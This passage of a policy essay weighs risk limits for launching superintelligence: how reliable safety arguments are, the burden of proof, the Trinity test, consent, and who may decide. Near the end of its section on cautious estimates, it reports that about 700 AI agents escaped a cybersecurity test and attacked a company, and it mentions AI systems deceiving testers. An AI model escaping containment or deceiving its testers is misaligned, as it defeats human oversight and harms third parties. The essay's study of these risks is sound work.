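How much these faults matter depends on the limit. If the surveys exaggerate the risk tenfold, the corrected median would be 1%, which is within Aaronson's limit of 2% but still a million times Russell's. A supporter of the strictest limits can therefore accept nearly all the critics' objections and still conclude that nobody should build superintelligence yet. A panel could not use either side's figures to determine when it had become safe enough.

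### Too strict to check, or too loose to accept

Ord and colleagues also use their formula in reverse, to find how reliable a safety argument would have to be. They take the Large Hadron Collider at CERN as an example and suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths out of a world population of 6.5 billion. If the safety report had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the risk of disaster given such a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They think it overly bold to assume so low a risk without further argument.

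The table does the same for limits on a single launch of superintelligence. For each limit, it shows the highest allowable chance that the safety argument is flawed, assuming that the risk is negligible if the argument is sound.

| Limit on the risk of one launch | If a flaw means a 1% risk | If a flaw means a 10% risk | If a flaw means a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 50 million |
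| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 in 100 | Any | 1 in 10 | 1 in 50 |

If between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 arguments have serious flaws, and a flawed argument leaves a 10% risk of catastrophe, the smallest risk that one argument can establish is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Any stricter limit would work as a permanent ban, because even a perfectly safe system could not be shown to meet it. People who would welcome a permanent ban would do better to argue for it openly, since a legislature that thought it was setting a condition would not have weighed what would be lost by never lifting the ban.

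A limit loose enough to check may allow more risk than people would accept. A 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths. That would be unacceptable by the reasoning Kent applied to colliders, and half of the Australians in the Queensland survey refused a 1% risk even for a large reward. People who accept Bostrom's or Jones's calculations could accept such a limit, as could many who take Binder's approach, which gave thresholds of around 1% and 0.1%. The dilemma therefore arises only for people who want a limit too strict to check.

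Operating experience could not show that the risk is small enough. Showing with 95% confidence that a yearly risk is below one in N requires running a machine for about 3 × N years without a failure. Thirty years without a failure would show only that the yearly risk was below 10%, and confirming Russell's limit of one in 100 million would take 300 million years. Lottery organisers do know that a ticket's chance of winning is less than one in a million, but they designed the draw and can check their calculations against the number of winners.

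A second argument could help a great deal. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. CERN's physicists did something similar with three arguments, each of which mattered only if the one before it failed. They argued first that any black hole made by the collider would evaporate at once, then that a stable one would keep an electric charge and so behave differently, and finally that stars would not have survived if the dangerous kind existed.

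It is hard to make the arguments independent. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, adding the second reduces the risk of error a thousandfold only if they are independent. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that they share a mistaken assumption that defeats both, the second argument reduces the risk at most tenfold. Physicists had evidence from stars that did not depend on their theory that black holes evaporate, but most arguments for the safety of a superintelligence would rely on the same few years of experience with the same kind of system.

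### Cautious estimates and the burden of proof

A regulator could apply the limit to a cautious upper estimate of the risk, as engineers routinely do, but Ord and colleagues warn that this is not enough. The bomb designers' upper estimate was 8 megatons, and the true yield was nearly twice that, because even a cautious estimate can be too low if the model behind it is wrong. The upper estimate of risk would have to include the chance that the whole argument was wrong.

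A law could set default values to account for the chance that a safety argument is flawed. Suppose it required the panel to assume at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that any single argument was flawed, and a 10% risk of catastrophe if it was. No developer could then claim a risk below 1 in 10,000 without a second, independent argument, however low its own estimate. The defaults would be rough, and choosing them would matter as much as choosing the limit. But they would be public, and a developer who thought them too harsh could try to show why.

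Russell would put the burden of proof on developers. In support, Price cites the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observed that people adjust the burden of proof to how bad a mistake would be. Emergency rooms treat many patients for heart attacks they are not having, because missing a real one is worse, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. On the night before the Challenger launch, the engineers in effect had to prove to their superiors that flying was unsafe. If the managers had instead needed proof that the seals would work in the cold, they would probably have waited.

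This is a good rule for deciding what happens when the evidence is unclear, and it gives companies a reason to pay for better evidence, but it doesn't make it any easier to show that a risk is as low as one in 100 million. The harm from mistakes also includes the deaths that a needless delay would cause, so people who disagree about the benefits of superintelligence will disagree about how strong the proof must be, just as they disagree about the limit. A government can't avoid relying on weak evidence by refusing to decide, because doing nothing is one of the options, as Price points out, and in this case nobody can show how dangerous that is either.

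Koessler and colleagues recommend using the limit mainly to set capability thresholds, which makes day-to-day decisions easier. But setting those thresholds still requires an uncertain estimate of how much risk a given capability creates, and for a system far beyond any that people have studied, that estimate is mostly guesswork.

Developers could at least test the method behind the estimate on smaller failures, as Ord and colleagues suggest for any estimate of a rare disaster. A method that predicts the chance of extinction should also predict how often AI systems deceive their testers or break out of a secure environment, and people can count those events. SMARTmania reports that in July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face after escaping from a cybersecurity test. Anyone whose method had predicted one such escape per century would have had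 to abandon it. A method that predicted small failures well for many years would deserve some trust about extinction, but only if extinction would have the same causes.

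## Who may accept the risk for everyone

Even if everyone trusted an estimate of the risk from superintelligence, someone would still need the authority to accept that risk for eight billion people. The closest precedent is Trinity, the first nuclear test, which American scientists and soldiers carried out in secret in July 1945.

### Trinity and the three-in-a-million limit

In 1942 Edward Teller asked about eight physicists at Berkeley whether a nuclear explosion might be hot enough to fuse the nitrogen in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. In a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe recalled finding this "incredibly unlikely". Another physicist, Emil Konopinski, later showed in detail why it could not happen. Bethe said that by the day of the Trinity test he was completely certain the atmosphere would not burn, and worried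 only about a component he had helped to design. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the test would destroy the world, which at first displeased General Leslie Groves, who ran the project.

Konopinski, Teller and a colleague ended their report by calling for further work, because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. That call troubles Häggström. Kent notes that they also left open a "distant probability" that the atmosphere might burn in a more complicated way than they had considered. But the report dates from 1946, after the Trinity test, and also considers much larger bombs, so it is weaker evidence of recklessness at Trinity than it seems.

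The limit Arthur Compton reportedly set, a three-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, is harder to establish. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1959 magazine article in which the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton, reported the limit and added that the calculated figure was "slightly less". In Buck's article, Compton also says it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run the chance of ending humanity, which is hard to reconcile with accepting a chance of nearly three in a million. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is one-ninth as large.

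Bethe wrote in the 1970s that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, that ignition was impossible, not a matter of probabilities, and that Compton had never seen the calculations. Kent replies that Compton could easily have corrected Buck and apparently never did, although he had little time before he died in 1962. If Compton did mean what Buck reported, he had decided by himself that about 7,000 expected deaths, in a world of 2.3 billion people, were acceptable for the sake of building the bomb.

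Bethe would probably have said that there was no risk for anyone to consent to. But everyone else on Earth depended on the physicists being right. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that for non-experts, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk.

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits the physicists with taking the danger seriously, but regrets that wartime secrecy ruled out outside review and that they had patriotic reasons to want a reassuring answer. They were also in a hurry, because after a postponement President Truman would have entered the Potsdam negotiations without knowing whether he had a bomb. Ord suggests that a second team could have studied the problem independently and a "red team" could have argued against going ahead. These precautions would have made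 the answer more reliable, but the same few people would still have decided for everyone, which Ord doubts even a whole nation was entitled to do.

### Why everyone cannot have a veto

Before a dangerous operation, a doctor has to explain the risk and get the patient's agreement. Häggström concludes that this rule of informed consent does not fit AI. A patient can refuse surgery without stopping anyone else from having it, but nobody could opt out of the risk from superintelligence. If each person had a veto, a single objector among eight billion people could block the launch. The same rule would forbid any large project that affects many people, and Häggström thinks it would have prevented most of the technological progress that made the world rich. But Hansson argues that anything less than a veto should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to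 opt out".

A veto would also favour the status quo. People dying of diseases that superintelligence might cure have not consented to the prohibition either, and requiring everyone's agreement to lift the ban, but not to keep it, would ignore what the ban imposes on them.

Some philosophers start instead from the idea that people have a right not to be put in danger. If even a tiny chance of killing someone violated this right, nobody could drive a car, so the right has to permit some risks. Steigleder observes in *Risk and Rights* that few have tried to work out which ones, and that the attempts so far are only sketches.

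Bostrom and Jones avoid this problem by adding up everyone's gains and losses. But as *Risk Ethics* explains, a large enough benefit to one person can then justify any harm to another. Adding up gains and losses also makes no moral distinction between running a risk for one's own benefit and exposing a stranger to the same risk for the same benefit, which is the difference between a patient's decision to have surgery and a company's decision to launch.

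### What could stand in for consent

Häggström thinks that even if individual consent fails, companies still need democratic consent from the population as a whole. He wants this to come through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In 2025, he saw neither condition being met.

Obtaining such consent by majority vote would allow 51% of people to gamble with the lives of the other 49%. Democracies usually justify outvoting a minority partly on the ground that it can campaign again and win next time. After a vote on superintelligence, there might be no next time for the losers, or for winners who regretted their choice. That is a reason to require more than a simple majority to lift the ban, though it doesn't show whether the threshold should be 60% or 90%.

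Governments could consent on behalf of their citizens, as they do when they sign treaties. This is practical, but about half the world's governments were not freely elected, and even an elected government may have won office on other issues. Consent from a ruler who expects to profit from the technology is weak evidence of what his people would accept.

Under hypothetical consent, a risk is acceptable if rational, well-informed people would agree to it, so nobody has to be asked. Rawls and Harsanyi both imagined people choosing without knowing their own place in society, but Rawls concluded that they would protect the worst-off and Harsanyi that they would maximise average welfare. The conclusion therefore reflects whatever attitude to risk one assumes at the start. Hypothetical consent is also a weak justification for a developer who could have asked people and chose not to.

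Hansson's alternative is more promising. He holds that each person has a moral right not to be exposed to risk, but that this right can be overridden if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. In road traffic, for example, drivers endanger one another, but nearly everyone gains from being able to travel and from ambulances and deliveries.

Superintelligence would not meet this condition as things stand. A farmer in Kenya imposes no comparable danger on the shareholders of an AI company in California, and nobody has guaranteed him a share of the benefits. Developers could try to make the exchange fair by paying people in advance. At the American value of $10 million per life, they would owe each person $100,000 for a 1% risk of death, or $800 trillion worldwide, which is about seven years of global output. For a risk of one in a million,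 they would owe only $10 each, or $80 billion in total, which the largest companies could raise. Governments use lower values of life in poorer countries, but applying them here would make it cheapest to endanger the poor. Paying people who cannot refuse would also compensate them for the risk without obtaining their consent.

### Whether the risk could be justified to those it kills

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory of contractualism makes Hansson's demand for a justification to each person more exact. Under it, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People object to a principle one at a time, so small benefits to millions cannot add up to outweigh one person's death.

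This is difficult to apply to risk. Imagine a vaccine that protects people from a disease with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing them, but itself kills one recipient in a million. Beforehand, everyone has good reason to take it. But if all eight billion people do, it will kill about 8,000 of them, and each will have died so that others could be safer. Johann Frick defends judging the vaccine by each person's prospects beforehand, which means the 8,000 have no complaint. His opponents judge it by what happens to people in the end. They say that somebody was almost certain to die, and that not knowing in advance who it would be does not make the deaths easier to justify.

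A superintelligence with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would expose each person to the same risk of death as the vaccine, so a test based on prospects treats the two alike. A test based on outcomes could even be more lenient towards the superintelligence, because it will probably have no victims, and if it does, no survivors will have profited at their expense. Most people would judge the superintelligence more harshly, because they think extinction is worse than the same expected number of separate deaths. Contractualism has trouble explaining why it is worse, since no one person can add the end of humanity to his objection to his own death, except through concern for his descendants.

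The theory is more useful in requiring that the gamble be acceptable from each person's own position, not on average. Someone killed by a launch could fairly object that she stood to gain almost nothing from it, or that the developer could have made it much safer by waiting a few years. A developer would therefore have to consider the people with the strongest reasons to refuse.

### Who gains from haste and who does not

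The old and the ill have the strongest reasons to hurry. If the risk falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's rule for when to launch implies that someone with a 10% chance of dying within the year, which is typical in the late eighties, should favour launching once the risk is down to 50%. A healthy person in his thirties, whose yearly chance of dying is about 0.2%, should wait until the risk is about 2%, although his limit would rise as he aged. Neither is irrational or unusually selfish. A single limit for humanity is a compromise between them, and averaging their life expectancies hides the fact that one of them loses.

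Income also affects how much risk people would accept. Jones points out that poor people would be more willing than rich people to risk their lives for much higher living standards. In his model with a coefficient of risk aversion of 2, an American who consumes $20,000 a year would accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4% in return for 10% growth. At $80,000 a year, the limit is 0.8%. With log utility, the two limits are much closer, at 1.9% and 1.5%. The model assumes that poor people's incomes would grow as fast as everyone else's, which is a large assumption because a handful of companies would own the technology.

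The gap is larger still for people in countries without AI companies, who would face the same danger. Bostrom's break-even risk of 33% for 20 extra years of life assumes that a person gets those years. If the person had only a one-in-four chance of getting them, the break-even risk would fall to 11%, and with no chance, they would have no reason to accept any risk. The first country to build superintelligence might also use it to stop others from following, which would make the gap permanent. A binding promise to share the benefits would therefore make a higher risk acceptable to more people without making the system any safer.

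Nobody can ask future people whether they accept the risk. If humanity died out, the people who would have been born later would never exist to complain, so contractualists find it hard to give them a say. But people born under a permanent dictatorship could complain that somebody had risked their freedom. A government could appoint a representative to speak for future people, although the representative would have to guess what they would want.

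### Candidates for the decision

Companies currently decide whether to take the risk for everyone. In 2026 they chose which models to release, and the White House accord on AI was voluntary, so a company that held back a model could later release it without anyone's permission. Amodei wants a law that would let outsiders block a release, but it is still only a proposal. Bove (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* that Russell called it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies take such a gamble with everyone's lives. Russell believes investors would replace any chief executive who stopped racing while others continued.

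Companies know their systems better than anyone else, and some have shown restraint when it cost them money. But when any of several developers can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for all, which Ord calls the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five companies each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one launches it is 41%. If a launch needed the agreement of three of the five, the chance would be under 1%. Companies that rely on the same tests would share many errors, so a vote would help less. It could also hold back a safe system.

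In March 1939 Fermi met Teller and Leo Szilard in New York to discuss whether to publish their evidence that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi wanted to publish, but he agreed to abide by a majority vote, which went against him. The vote restrained only the three of them, and a French team published similar results that spring.

A single state could bind every company on its territory, and an elected government is answerable to its voters. But the United States has only about 4% of the world's people, and if one state had the right to decide, others would too. Germany's wartime leaders, like the Trinity physicists, considered the possibility of ending the world. According to Ord, Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, recalled that Werner Heisenberg would not tell him for certain whether a nuclear reaction could be kept under control. Hitler was not pleased that the Earth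 might turn into "a glowing star", but he also joked about it.

A treaty body could represent more of the people at risk, depending on who joined. The council in the MIRI researchers' proposed treaty would start with the United States and China, which together have just over a fifth of the world's population. If every member of the United Nations had one vote, the smallest 97 countries could form a majority with only a few per cent of the world's people. Weighting votes by population would give India and China over a third of the total. A treaty could require both a majority of states and a majority of people, and also the agreement of the countries able to build the system, since no decision would hold without them. Distrust may prevent any such arrangement. Niels Bohr hoped to avoid a nuclear arms race by making the Soviet Union a partner on the bomb, but Churchill quickly dismissed the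 idea.

A global referendum would come closest to asking everyone, but no existing institution could run one, and many governments would not allow an honest count. About three in ten people are under 18, so a vote limited to adults would exclude the people with the most years to lose while including those with the most to gain from moving quickly.

A citizens' assembly picks ordinary people at random, pays them to attend and lets them question experts for weeks or months before they decide. A worldwide assembly of 1,000 would have about 180 members from India, 170 from China and 40 from the United States. Its members would know far more about the issue than poll respondents do, and unlike politicians they would not be thinking about re-election. But nobody would have elected them, and whoever picked the experts could influence the result. An assembly is therefore better suited to recommending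 a risk limit and how to share the benefits than to giving final permission. A treaty body could then adopt the limit or explain publicly why it had not.

### Nuclear weapons as a precedent

Elected governments already expose the whole world to catastrophic risk. Ord thinks a large nuclear war could darken the sky with soot, ruin harvests and possibly cause human extinction. The American, British and French governments keep nuclear weapons without ever having asked Brazilians or Nigerians for permission. If that is legitimate, an elected government could claim the same right to accept a small risk from superintelligence on everyone's behalf.

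Nuclear-armed states may have no legitimate authority to impose the risk of nuclear war on everyone else. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A long-standing practice that most governments reject is a poor precedent for imposing the risk of superintelligence. Even people who defend nuclear weapons usually argue that they deter attack by others who have them. A working ban on superintelligence would remove the equivalent argument for building it, because no rival would have it.

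The risks also differ in size. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 over a century, a twentieth of the 2% that Aaronson would accept. Governments have also dismantled tens of thousands of nuclear warheads since the 1980s, but they might have no way to withdraw a superintelligence.

The precedent does support one kind of authority. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries agreed not to build nuclear weapons, and in return the nuclear powers promised to share civilian technology and work towards disarmament. That was roughly the fair exchange Hansson asks for, although many of the countries without weapons complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their promises. Those countries had to bargain with states that already had the bomb. Under a prohibition on superintelligence, countries without AI companies could demand a share of the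 benefits and a say over the risk limit while the states that wanted to launch still needed their agreement.
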